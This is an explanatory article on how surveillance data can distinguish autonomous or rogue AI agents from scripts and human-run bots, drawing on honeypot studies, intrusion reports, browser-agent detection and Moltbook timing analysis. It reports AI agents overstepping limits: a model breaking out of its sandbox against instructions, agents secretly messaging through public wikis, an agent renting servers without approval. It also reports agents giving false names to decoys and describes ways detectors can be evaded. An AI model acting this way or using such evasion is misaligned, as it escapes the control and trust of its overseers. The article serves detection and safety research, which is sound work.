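# Telling Autonomous AI Agents Apart from Human-Operated Bots in Surveillance Data

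## What has to be told apart

Surveillance of AI agents means collecting and sorting records of online activity to find and count AI systems that act outside human control. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It chooses an action, such as searching the web, writing code or sending a message, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and control loop. The *operator* is the person or organisation that set the agent running and could in principle direct or stop it. Observers seldom see the model, harness or operator, so they have to infer what produced the accounts, network logs, payments and complaints that they do see.

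Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from security, open-source investigation and AI safety for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), asking how an outsider might detect an agent beyond human control. In June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case on which to try their methods. Real incidents followed within weeks. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026).

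Most sightings are murkier than that. Take an invented one. An account on a coding site posts around the clock for a week. A payment record ties it to a rented server. Its profile reads "I am a free AI and nobody owns me." At least seven explanations fit:

- A *scripted bot* runs the account: a program that follows rules written in advance, with no model choosing its actions. Somebody typed the profile text once.
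- A person is posing as an AI, for money, attention or fun.
- A person is prompting an agent step by step, reading each result before typing the next instruction.
- The account belongs to a *delegated agent*, which picks its own steps while pursuing a goal its operator wants. The operator may even have told it to play a free AI.
- An agent is defying an operator who is still around.
- An agent has no operator left.
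- The sighting is a *false flag*: somebody planted the evidence so that the blame for an act falls on someone or something else.

A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that nobody effectively controls and that either acts against or beyond what its operator wants or has no operator left. Only the defiant agent and the ownerless one can qualify. Calling any of the others rogue is a *misattribution*, the assigning of an observed act to the wrong kind of actor, and it happens easily. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an agent that attackers had built to take over exposed AI models, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Three days later, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered what appears to be the same agent. An agent that does what its criminal owners built it to do is a delegated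 agent, not a rogue one.

The two rogue explanations do not stand on equal footing either. Agents that overstep a living operator are on record. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results publicly on GitHub, against an explicit instruction to post them only to Slack. In that case and the others IST reviewed, the agents seem to have been fixed on the assigned task rather than on any wider goal. Full escape, after which no one could get the agent back, was still hypothetical on October 9, 2026, according to Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. (An agent could also end up ownerless without escaping anything, if its operator forgot about it and left a payment card on file.)

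A real case from February 2026 comes close to the invented one. An account named MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on a volunteer maintainer of a popular Python library who had rejected its code. The maintainer plotted the account's activity and found a continuous stretch of 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. This was good evidence that an agent was running by itself, but it didn't show whether somebody had told it to retaliate. An anonymous person then came forward as the operator and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the maintainer put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece unprompted, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. Even if the agent wrote the piece unprompted, it was not a rogue agent, because the operator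 could have switched it off at any time but kept it running for six more days.

### Four questions inside "is it autonomous?"

The Rathbun dispute drags on partly because "autonomous" bundles together four questions that need different evidence.

*Is it automated?* An account or visitor is automated if software, rather than a person's hands, produces its actions. Knowing this is almost useless by itself, because so much traffic is automated. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026 to bots (Fortune, 2026). Automation also doesn't imply bad intent. In *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, which used data from 2016, Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft treated detecting automation and detecting spam as separate tasks, because either a person or a program may run a spam account. They had four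 people label each account rather than rely on what accounts said about themselves. The labellers agreed with one another 89% of the time on average, but a leading detection tool agreed with them only 48% of the time. Many accounts mix human and automated activity. An earlier study they cite sorted its Twitter sample into humans, "cyborgs" and bots in the ratio 5:4:1.

Software designed for a language model does not prove that a model is choosing the actions. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (2026) analyzes a Windows program called Remote AI Agent, whose 11 tools include taking screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. The controls suit an AI working one step at a time better than they suit a person. But when the analysts ran the program in a sandbox, the server that assigns its jobs rejected its registration, and they never saw who or what was issuing the commands.

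It can be hard to tell whether a person is currently directing an agent, because the agent and its user often share one machine and one connection. The bot-detection vendor HUMAN Security studied ten days of traffic from publicly reachable installations of OpenClaw, a free harness for AI agents that people run on their own computers. The company was highly confident in its reading of most of the traffic, but it could not definitively attribute every request to the agent acting alone, because agent activity and direct use were often hard to distinguish.

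*Could anyone stop it, and does it serve anyone's wishes?* These questions bear on loss of control, which *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) defines as a state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, or return the system to a safe state. Someone may be able to stop a system even when it serves nobody's wishes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent weeks trading messages on public wikis while they were supposed to be working on a web research benchmark. Nobody had wanted that. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents were models OpenAI was still training, so the company could presumably have shut them down. But as long as the company did not know what they were doing, its power to stop them was only theoretical,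 and it seems fair to say that nobody effectively controlled them in those weeks.

| Explanation | Automated? | Model choosing the actions? | Person directing it now? | Could anyone stop it? | Serves anyone's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Yes | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Person posing as an AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent prompted step by step | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
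| Delegated agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent defying a living operator | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, once someone notices | The task, perhaps, but not the means |
| Agent with no operator left | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps its host or model provider | Not any longer |
| False flag | Either | Either | Either | Either | Usually the planter's |

A scripted bot runs automatically without a model. In a delegated agent, a model chooses every step and nobody is typing, but the operator can still stop it with a keystroke. A delegated agent differs from a rogue agent only in the last two columns of the table. This makes the two hard to tell apart, because outside observers have the least evidence for those columns.

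### What each kind of record can reach

*Telemetry* means the records a system keeps of requests, commands, logins and timings. Bollinger and colleagues sort agents' traces by who can access them. Anyone can collect open traces, while semi-open traces require access to a platform or network. Closed traces, which are the most informative, require internal access or legal process.

Platform logs record account names, posts, edits and times. They mainly help show whether an account is automated, though the content of the posts can suggest a language model. Analysts often reduce timing to a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean; a low value means the intervals are regular. All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues consulted on timing doubted it as a main indicator, because a capable agent can limit its activity to office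 hours. Names are even weaker evidence because anyone can type them, although they were an accurate clue in the OpenAI case. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made more than 15,000 edits on the wiki at the centre of that case, and that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

A *honeypot* is a decoy system set up to attract and record intruders. Since it has no legitimate users, every visit is suspect. Its owner can also plant text in it and watch whether a visitor responds as a language model would, which helps determine who or what is choosing the visitor's actions. Honeypots reveal little about who launched the visitor or could call it back, and they miss every agent with no reason to visit.

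Payment records can help investigators find the cardholder, who might be able to stop the agent, but they don't show whether the agent acted independently. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyist network rented five large servers without human approval and ran up a $6,531.30 bill in 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). The bill, which Amazon later cut to $1,894, went to the operator. The rented server in the invented sighting is therefore weak evidence for or against independence. The absence of a payment is weak evidence too, since an agent might break into someone else's machines instead of renting.

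User reports come from people who encountered an agent or were running one. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went through more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. A transcript can contain both the instruction and what the model did, so it is direct evidence of whether the agent went against somebody's wishes. But these reports are a selective sample, because a report exists only if a person noticed something, understood it and shared it, and people share the startling cases. Some people also invent cases. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many of the supposed agents turned out to be operated by people.

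Developers' internal logs are the most informative source. They record a model's inputs and outputs and tie them to a customer account, so they can show that a model chose an action or that a person prompted it, though they may show neither. The evaluation group METR (2026) used transcripts provided by OpenAI to report that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to talk to one another before the Hugging Face intrusion. But *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's vendor sees only the calls to its model, while the victim sees only the agent's actions. Neither can link the calls to the actions without the other's data. Operators can make this linking harder. Rathbun's operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company had the whole picture, and an agent that runs on a downloaded model at home leaves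 no vendor log at all.

A security practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that network defenders do not record whether an attack involved AI, because the answer makes no difference to stopping it. This gap also affects any attempt to study past attacks.

### What disease and cyber surveillance can lend

To count things they cannot see directly, epidemiologists first fix a case definition, then grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, and monitor continuously so that they can notice a rise above the baseline. Bollinger and colleagues think the monitoring of AI agents should resemble this more than a series of incident investigations, because control may be lost gradually. The terms epidemiologists use to judge a test also apply here. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test catches, *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it clears, and *positive predictive value*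 is the share of flagged cases that are true.

The comparison with epidemiology fails in three ways. First, a bot may be carrying out an operator's instructions, whereas a pathogen has no operator. Second, people can profit from faking an autonomous agent, since a convincing "free AI" can draw an audience or sell a crypto token. Third, a laboratory can confirm a case of measles from a sample, but the nearest equivalent for an agent is the developer's internal log, which belongs to a company with a stake in the result and in some cases does not exist. Without such confirmation, it is hard even to measure a test's sensitivity, because nobody has a list of true cases to check it against.

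Cyber attribution, which tries to establish who was behind an intrusion, suits the problem better in one respect, because its practitioners expect deception, including false flags. But they usually ask which people acted. Bollinger and colleagues write that with a suspected rogue agent, the question changes from "who?" to "what?" Even an unfamiliar hacking group has politics, funders and habits that help investigators narrow down what it probably wants. One investigator interviewed for the study called a rogue agent "a decontextualised threat" because it has none of that background. Bollinger and colleagues accept this description for an agent that has left its home system, but not for one inside a bank or a ministry, where its task and permissions are known.

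Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and advised defenders to treat both alike. That is sensible advice for keeping intruders out, but following it would mean giving up on counting rogue agents. To count them, it is probably better to accept that single clues are weak and to state exactly how weak they are, mainly by using two quantities.

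A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If 60% of delegated agents post through the night and 15% of human impostors do, night posting has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a delegated agent.

The *base rate* is the share of true cases among everything examined. If 10 of 10,000 suspicious accounts are rogue agents, the base rate is 0.1%, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will produce about 100 false alarms and find at most 10 rogue agents.

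## Is a language model choosing the actions?

The owner of a server or website can record incoming requests but cannot see whether a script, a person or a language model is writing them. Two differences are visible in the record. A script can react only to replies that its author foresaw, while a person or a model reads whatever comes back and chooses the next step accordingly. A person needs time to read and type, while a script or a model can respond within seconds. An observer therefore looks for a visitor that understands the replies it gets and responds faster than anyone can type.

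Two mixed cases are harder to classify. An attacker may have asked a model to write a script beforehand, so the commands have a model's style although no model is running during the attack. Or a person may paste commands from a chatbot into the target and paste the results back, so the model composes the commands but the person decides whether to run each one.

### Hidden instructions and a stopwatch

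*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) described one of the first honeypots meant for AI agents, run at the research group Palisade Research. Reworr and Volkov took a standard decoy that imitates a weakly protected server and hid *prompt injections* (text planted for a language model to follow) in its login banner, its files and the output of common commands. One message mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A visitor who entered "Washington" had evidently read the message and known the answer, which an ordinary attack script cannot do. The decoy then displayed a request for the visitor's original purpose and goals.

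A curious person could also type "Washington", so Reworr and Volkov added a time limit to exclude people. Their own test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several. Most ordinary bots on the decoy also responded that fast, so the limit would have been useless without the hidden message, which was meant to exclude scripts.

Over about three months, decoys on ten network addresses recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One session followed the planted instructions in a median of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. Another also followed them but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person playing along. By December 2025, the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.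 The 14 potential agents came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate visitors.

Counts this small are hard to interpret. An error rate of one in a million attempts would have been enough to produce all eight of the original suspects, and nobody had measured the error rate. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, Reworr listed accuracy, precision and recall as still to be established. The true number could also be higher, because the count missed agents that ignored the planted text. Real traffic is little help for calibration. In *SoK*, a review of honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) complain of a "data desert" because decoys on the open internet mostly collect crude automated attacks.

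Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) later tested how well the method still worked. In *Say Shibboleth*, they had five recent models attack a decoy containing a planted request to state which model they were. No agent gave its own name in any of the 30 runs. The team examined what the agents wrote in 21 of those runs. The agent recognised the request as a prompt injection in all 21, and went on to call the server a trap in 12.

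That result makes planted text a poor way to identify which model is attacking, but it may still reveal that a model is reading, though it would also alert the model. The agents sent something to the address in the planted message 27 times, usually an empty reply, a placeholder or a false name. A script would be unlikely to act on a request written in English.

The 1.7-second limit has held up less well. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues print in detail, an agent running Kimi K3 left gaps of roughly three to nine seconds between most of its requests, so the old rule would have classed it as a person. But during one nine-second gap it wrote a 62-word account of some engineering checks, a rate of more than 400 words a minute. Writing speed is probably a better guide than delay, though it mainly rules out a person typing, since someone pasting prepared text can be just as fast.

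### Four signatures in one intrusion

Most defenders have no purpose-built trap and must work from whatever an intruder leaves behind. The most detailed public attempt is *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), a report by the security company Sysdig on an intrusion of May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into an exposed notebook server, found cloud credentials, used them to obtain a login key, and ran eight short sessions on a gateway server over 113 seconds, copying out an internal database. Sysdig calls this the first intrusion it has captured that was driven by an AI agent. Sysdig sells attack-detection software, so it gains from announcing a new kind of attacker, but Clark prints many of the commands with their times, so readers can check the argument.

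Clark grants that a sophisticated script could be just as fast and run just as many sessions in parallel. Clark asks whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or something composed them on the spot, and the report gives four signs of the latter.

One sign that a model was choosing the actions is that the database queries look improvised. The last of them requested six tables. The set resembles the tables of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, except that Langflow has never had a table called "credential". Since nothing on the gateway server identified the application, Clark concludes that a model was guessing from general knowledge. However, a model writing a script the day before could have made the same guess. It also may not have been a guess, because the attacker had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before the first query for "credential". Clark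 does not report what that request returned. If "credential" was on the list, the attacker read it there, which would be evidence against a fixed script but only weak evidence against a person, who could read a short list and type a one-line query in eight seconds.

The second sign is a planning comment in Chinese at the start of one block of commands, which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." Clark argues that a script written in advance would not contain an internal monologue. This is fair for most handwritten scripts, but models comment their code freely, and one could have left this remark in a script, although it reads more like a note between two steps. The comment does almost nothing to rule out a person pasting commands, because it would have been copied along with them. Clark instead rules out a person because the commands came from six network addresses at a "sub-second"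 pace. But the commands printed with times are 8 to 22 seconds apart, and the addresses varied because the attacker sent the traffic through a relay service, which would have had the same effect if a person were typing.

Clark also finds that the commands suit a machine reader. They print divider lines between results, cut listings off at 30 or 40 lines, turn off page-by-page display and bundle six queries into one. Dividers help a program split up the output, and short listings keep a model's limited working memory from filling. Clark also says that "every command" discards error messages, but none of the three database queries that Clark reproduces does so. Clark concedes that a well-made human script might have any one of these five features and bases the argument on their appearing together. The combination is good evidence that a model wrote the commands but weak evidence about when,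 because commands written earlier would have the same features if they were run from a stored script or pasted in.

The last sign is that the attacker reused values from earlier output. The attacker took the database password from a file displayed 13 seconds earlier, and picked the login key from a list of stored secrets about 20 seconds after requesting the list. Clark admits that a script could do this with enough parsing code. The password file has a standard layout, so extracting the password would be easy, and a search for "ssh" might be enough to pick the right secret. People also reuse what they have just read, so only the pace makes a human operator unlikely here.

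A live agent is the most likely explanation. A script could have got through those 113 seconds only if its writer had anticipated a good deal, and a person would have had to do a lot of very quick pasting. But the case is less "clear-cut" than Clark says, and it covers only the later part of the attack. By Clark's timeline, 62 minutes passed between the search for credentials and their first use, although the text at one point mentions a four-minute gap. The whole chain took about 69 minutes, although the summary gives the time as "under one hour". A person would have had plenty of time to look through what the search had found and start an agent on the next stage.

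The report quotes Clark as saying, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." By that description, the agent would be a delegated one, acting for an attacker rather than for itself.

Attackers sometimes reveal by accident that they are using a language model. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, identified both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) from session logs and configuration files the attacker had left exposed. Defenders cannot rely on such mistakes, so Pasquini and colleagues tried to build decoys that draw out similar information.

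### Making a visitor reveal its model

The title *Say Shibboleth* refers to a biblical story in which people revealed their identity by how they pronounced one word. The paper's decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as login keys, but release it only after the visitor supplies certain information. The request looks like a normal part of the service and never addresses the visitor as an AI. As in a real attack, the defender sees only what reaches the decoy.

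The first of two kinds of information is a declaration by the agent. One decoy will not open a session until the connecting software names the model it uses. Agents usually comply, though they often give a false name first. They gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. One agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 41 different names and gave its true name once. The researchers found that discarding placeholders and a list of retired or commonly borrowed names, then accepting the first name left, identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

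The second kind is behavioural. Before releasing the keys, the decoy demands short pieces of writing, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. Models differ in how they word and organise such texts, and the researchers call the difference an accent. Their classifier works as follows:

1. It breaks each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to strings that few texts contain.
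2. It averages the counts over everything the agent wrote in the run, which yields one profile per run.
3. It compares this profile with a stored average profile for each known model and picks the closest.

The team ran 15 models in up to three general-purpose harnesses, plus Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, on seven kinds of attack. To see whether the results would carry over to new attacks and harnesses, they also trained the writing classifier without one kind of attack, or without one harness, then tested it on what they had left out. The table gives the share of runs in which they named the right model on the two decoys that collect both kinds of evidence. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

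| Evidence used | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar kind of attack | Unfamiliar harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88–90% | 88–90% | 88–90% |
| Writing only | 45–54% | 36–54% | 41–51% |
| Both | 91–92% | 91–92% | 90–92% |

The combined figure holds up in unfamiliar conditions mostly because it relies on the declared name, which requires no training to read. Identification from writing alone does far better than chance but is wrong about half the time. Shell commands may distinguish models better than writing does. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier system, Trace, that identified the right model family from commands alone in 98% of sessions, though with only seven models and a single scenario.

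An operator can tell an agent to lie. When the researchers told six models to give a fake name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also became less accurate, because it accepts any plausible name. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. The researchers then changed the combined method to accept a declared name only if they hold writing samples from that model, which brought its accuracy back up to 79%. This fix worked partly because all three fake names belonged to models outside the set of 15, so the new rule could reject them. An agent told to pose as one of the 15 would get past it. The instructions also did not ask the agents to disguise their writing, and an operator could presumably have a second model rewrite everything.

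To identify the harness, the team built another decoy that contains no questions and records how the visitor's software handles three situations. Some harnesses blank out the middle of a password before passing it to the model, each in its own way. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once or one after another. These differences identified the right harness in 92% of runs across Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Claude Code ran with only one model, which no other harness used, so its 96% result could partly reflect the model.

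Pasquini and colleagues use the blanked-out password only to tell harnesses apart, but it may also be one of the better single signs that there is a harness at all, at least until people start to fake it. A script or person reading the decoy's page would get the whole password and send all of it back, so a visitor who submits it with the middle missing is probably a model whose harness hid those characters.

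However, none of the percentages measures how well the method separates agents from anything else, so its specificity is unknown. Every run in the tests came from an AI agent that the researchers had started themselves, and none came from people or ordinary scripts. The 90% is the share of known agents matched to the right candidate, not the probability that a flagged intruder is an AI. The writing classifier always picks the closest known model, so it would attribute a log entry to a model even if a person had filled it in.

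Decoys also record a biased sample of agents. Pasquini and colleagues cite work on an attack agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Decoys may therefore miss the agents of careful operators.

### Agents in web browsers

Websites face the same question with visitors who shop, book and post, and here researchers have included at least some people in their tests. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply in a forum. Each agent did 1,000 trials, and the students contributed 546 sessions in total. The site recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

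Behaviour separated the students from the agents almost perfectly. The students left 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, with a lot of variation, while the agents that typed left under 10. Several agents pasted whole texts. The students' mouse pointers travelled across the page, whereas the agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value and sensitivity and have a maximum of 1. The score was 0.82 using browser features alone, 0.9994 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both.

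The scores drop when the classifier is tested on a new task. A classifier trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third scored between 0.63 and 0.80 from behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser features added. The browser features may inflate the second set of scores. The students used their own computers and the agents ran on computers belonging to the researchers or the agents' vendors, so a classifier can do well by recognising the machine. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that people and agents never share a browser fingerprint in practice.

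The paper gives no separate false-positive rate, but its test data show roughly how high it could be. A fifth of the sessions were held back for testing, including about 109 human ones. A perfect score means that the classifier flagged none of these as an agent. With no errors in 109 independent trials, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of trials). The sessions were not really independent, because each student contributed several. On a site where 1% of visits come from agents, a 3% error rate would mean that about three in four flagged visitors were people.

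*FP-Agent* also leaves out scripted bots. The jumping pointer and rapid typing come from the software that operates the browser, which ordinary scripts often use too. The study therefore provides evidence about telling agents from students, but little about telling a model from a script.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested scripts as well as AI agents. The researchers sent six AI agents and six conventional scrapers and browser scripts to decoy websites, and analysed 1,383 visits. Their classifier, which left out the simplest scrapers, predicted which tool, or which kind of human-run browser, had made each visit. It was correct 60% of the time from the network address and 45% from the opening message of the encrypted connection. Browser details raised accuracy to 93%, and all the data together raised it to 99.3%.

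Much of this success again comes from recognising the computers that agents run on. ChatGPT's agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen size that no other tool had, and Skyvern, another agent, reported 32 cores. These values describe the rented machines on which the vendors run their agents. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to identify and often opened connections exactly as a human-run browser does. "Stealth" settings frequently made agents easier to identify by producing odd combinations of features, such as a browser that reports two different version numbers.

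The human visitors in this study were the researchers, using two Linux laptops, so any false-positive rate calculated from it would apply only to those laptops, not to the public. Neither study tests agents against both scripts and a fair number of people, since this one has hardly any people and the other has no scripts.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, try to identify the model behind a browsing agent from its actions on a page. They assume that the site has already done the hard part, establishing by other means that the visitor is automated. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that any differences would come from the agents' software. A match from their method can identify that software, but the operator may be using it with a different model. Analysts who chain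 such tools together inherit the errors of the first step, which has been tested the least.

### Who set the goal?

Even if an analyst establishes that a DeepSeek model running in Hermes Agent broke into a server, that doesn't show who chose the target. Anyone can download both the model and the harness. A criminal could have directed the agent at the server, a company could have hired someone to test its own defences with it, or the agent could have strayed from a harmless task. The model's characteristic patterns and the harness's time limits would probably be much the same in each case. In *Say Shibboleth*, the agents carried out all the test attacks on the researchers' instructions, and the method would not have detected a difference if they had chosen the target themselves.

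A positive result also does not show that the agent was working alone, because a person may have been approving or correcting its steps.

Of the techniques described here, only the second stage of Palisade's honeypot tries to identify the agent's goal, by asking for its original instructions. In the session that passed both of the other tests, the agent did not reveal them. If it had, the analyst would have had no evidence beyond the agent's own statement, and agents that give false names may also give false instructions.

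## Is a person prompting it? Evidence from timing and interruptions

A language model may write everything an account posts while a person decides when it posts and on what subject. Outsiders trying to detect this often have little evidence except the time of each post, which most public sites show.

The main test case is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which opened in late January 2026. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. News of this spread worldwide, along with the suspicion that people had prompted the agents to do it.

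### The wake-up cycle

Moltbook's agents typically ran on the OpenClaw harness. Its scheduler, the *heartbeat*, wakes the agent at fixed intervals to work through a checklist, after which the agent goes idle. The default interval in OpenClaw's documentation is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.

An owner had an agent join Moltbook by sending it a link to the site's instructions, which included an item for the agent to add to its checklist. According to this item, which Willison (2026) quoted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the agent should fetch Moltbook's latest instructions and follow them if at least four hours had passed since its last visit. On each visit, the agent read the feed and decided whether to post or comment.

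An owner can also tell the agent to post at any moment, regardless of its schedule. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) therefore reasoned that prompting should make the timing of posts irregular. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks and calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between each author's posts. Li excluded comments, because an agent may write them immediately in response to a mention, and discarded intervals under one second as duplicates.

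Two invented accounts, each with six posts and therefore five intervals, illustrate the calculation. The first account's intervals are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, with a mean of 4. The squared deviations from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63 hours, and dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of 0.16. The second account's intervals are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 8 and 10 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.1 hours and the coefficient is 1.03. By Li's reading, the first account is probably an agent acting on its own, and a person is probably prompting the second.

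Li classified only the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, because a coefficient based on very few intervals is unstable. Of these, 15.3% scored under 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored over 1.0, which Li treats as prompted. The other 29.9% fell in between. The paper still includes results from an earlier version that used fewer days of data and a minimum of three posts, in which 26.5% scored under 0.5 and 36.8% scored over 1.0.

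### Six viral themes and a comment farm

For each of six themes that had attracted attention, Li then found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up the coefficient of the account that wrote it. The first accounts to mention consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", the new religion, all scored over 1.0. The first anti-human account scored 0.88. The first accounts to mention a secret language and to write "my human" had posted too little to classify. Since none of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people.

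Four classifiable authors are too few to support that. In the earlier version of the data, which this analysis seems to use, 73.5% of classifiable authors were outside the autonomous group, so four authors picked at random would all be outside it 29% of the time (0.735 to the fourth power). With the final figures, the chance is 51%. The keywords are also broad. "Existence" counts as consciousness, and "humans are" counts as anti-human content. The earliest "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so its author may have had nothing to do with the posts that went viral.

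A coefficient describes an account, not any one post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for 80 hours, and its owner prompts one extra post halfway between two of the scheduled ones. The coefficient rises from 0 to only 0.15, so the account still looks very regular, even if the extra post is the one that gets news coverage.

Timing can also link accounts to one another. If one program runs several accounts and works through a list of posts, its accounts will comment on the same post in quick succession. Li found four accounts, led by EnronEnjoyer, that together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected up to that point. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all their comments with readable timestamps came on February 5, at an average of 82 a minute.

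Li infers that one person controlled all four accounts. A short gap between their arrivals would be weak evidence on its own, because unrelated programs that watch the same list of new posts also arrive close together. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, found that 52% of posts with comments got their first within a minute. But Li's four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, so new posts appearing in the feed don't easily explain why they arrived seconds apart. Together with the shared burst on February 5, this makes a single operator likely.

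The accounts were probably not ordinary agents following Moltbook's instructions either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that from January 31 those instructions limited each agent to 100 comments a day, with at least 20 seconds between comments. After February 5, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%. Other operations took their place, some posting in batches less than a second apart and some every three seconds, so a detector tuned to 12-second gaps would have missed them.

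### What a low coefficient means

Li's method works only if an agent left alone posts at nearly every wake-up, which Moltbook's early instructions did not call for. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary of those instructions, describes the heartbeat as a "gentle reminder" and has the agent consider posting if at least 24 hours have passed since its last post.

Suppose that an agent wakes every *T* hours and posts with a fixed probability *q* each time, whatever it did before. The number of cycles from one post to the next, *N*, then follows a geometric distribution:

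P(*N* = *k*) = (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1) × *q*

This distribution has a mean of 1/*q* and a variance of (1 − *q*)/*q*². The interval between posts is *T* × *N* hours, so its mean is *T*/*q* and its standard deviation is *T*√(1 − *q*)/*q*. Dividing the second by the first gives

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *q*)

The coefficient doesn't depend on the length of the cycle. It is under 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three in four wake-ups (1 − *q* < 0.25). An agent that posts at half of them has a coefficient of 0.71 even if nobody is prompting it.

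Random skipping cannot explain scores well above 1, because √(1 − *q*) never exceeds 1, although a short record may score above 1 by chance. Restricted hours and schedule changes can. OpenClaw lets owners restrict the heartbeat to certain hours of the day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions that the site cut its check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's data. The table gives the coefficients of invented accounts that nobody prompts.

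| Unprompted account | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Script that posts every 4 hours | 0 | Very regular |
| Agent that wakes every 4 hours and posts 9 times in 10 | 0.32 | Regular |
| Same agent, posting half the time | 0.71 | Mixed |
| Same agent, posting 1 time in 6 | 0.91 | Mixed |
| Agent that posts at 9:00, 13:00, 17:00 and 21:00 every day | 0.58 | Mixed |
| Agent that posts every 4 hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Irregular |

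The script gets the best possible score for autonomy although no model is choosing anything. Li argues that a steady four-hour rhythm is difficult to fake because keeping it up takes sustained effort. But any computer can run a program every four hours, and Li concedes elsewhere in the paper that operators could schedule their prompts. A low coefficient is therefore good evidence that something is posting on a schedule, but no evidence that a model is making the decisions.

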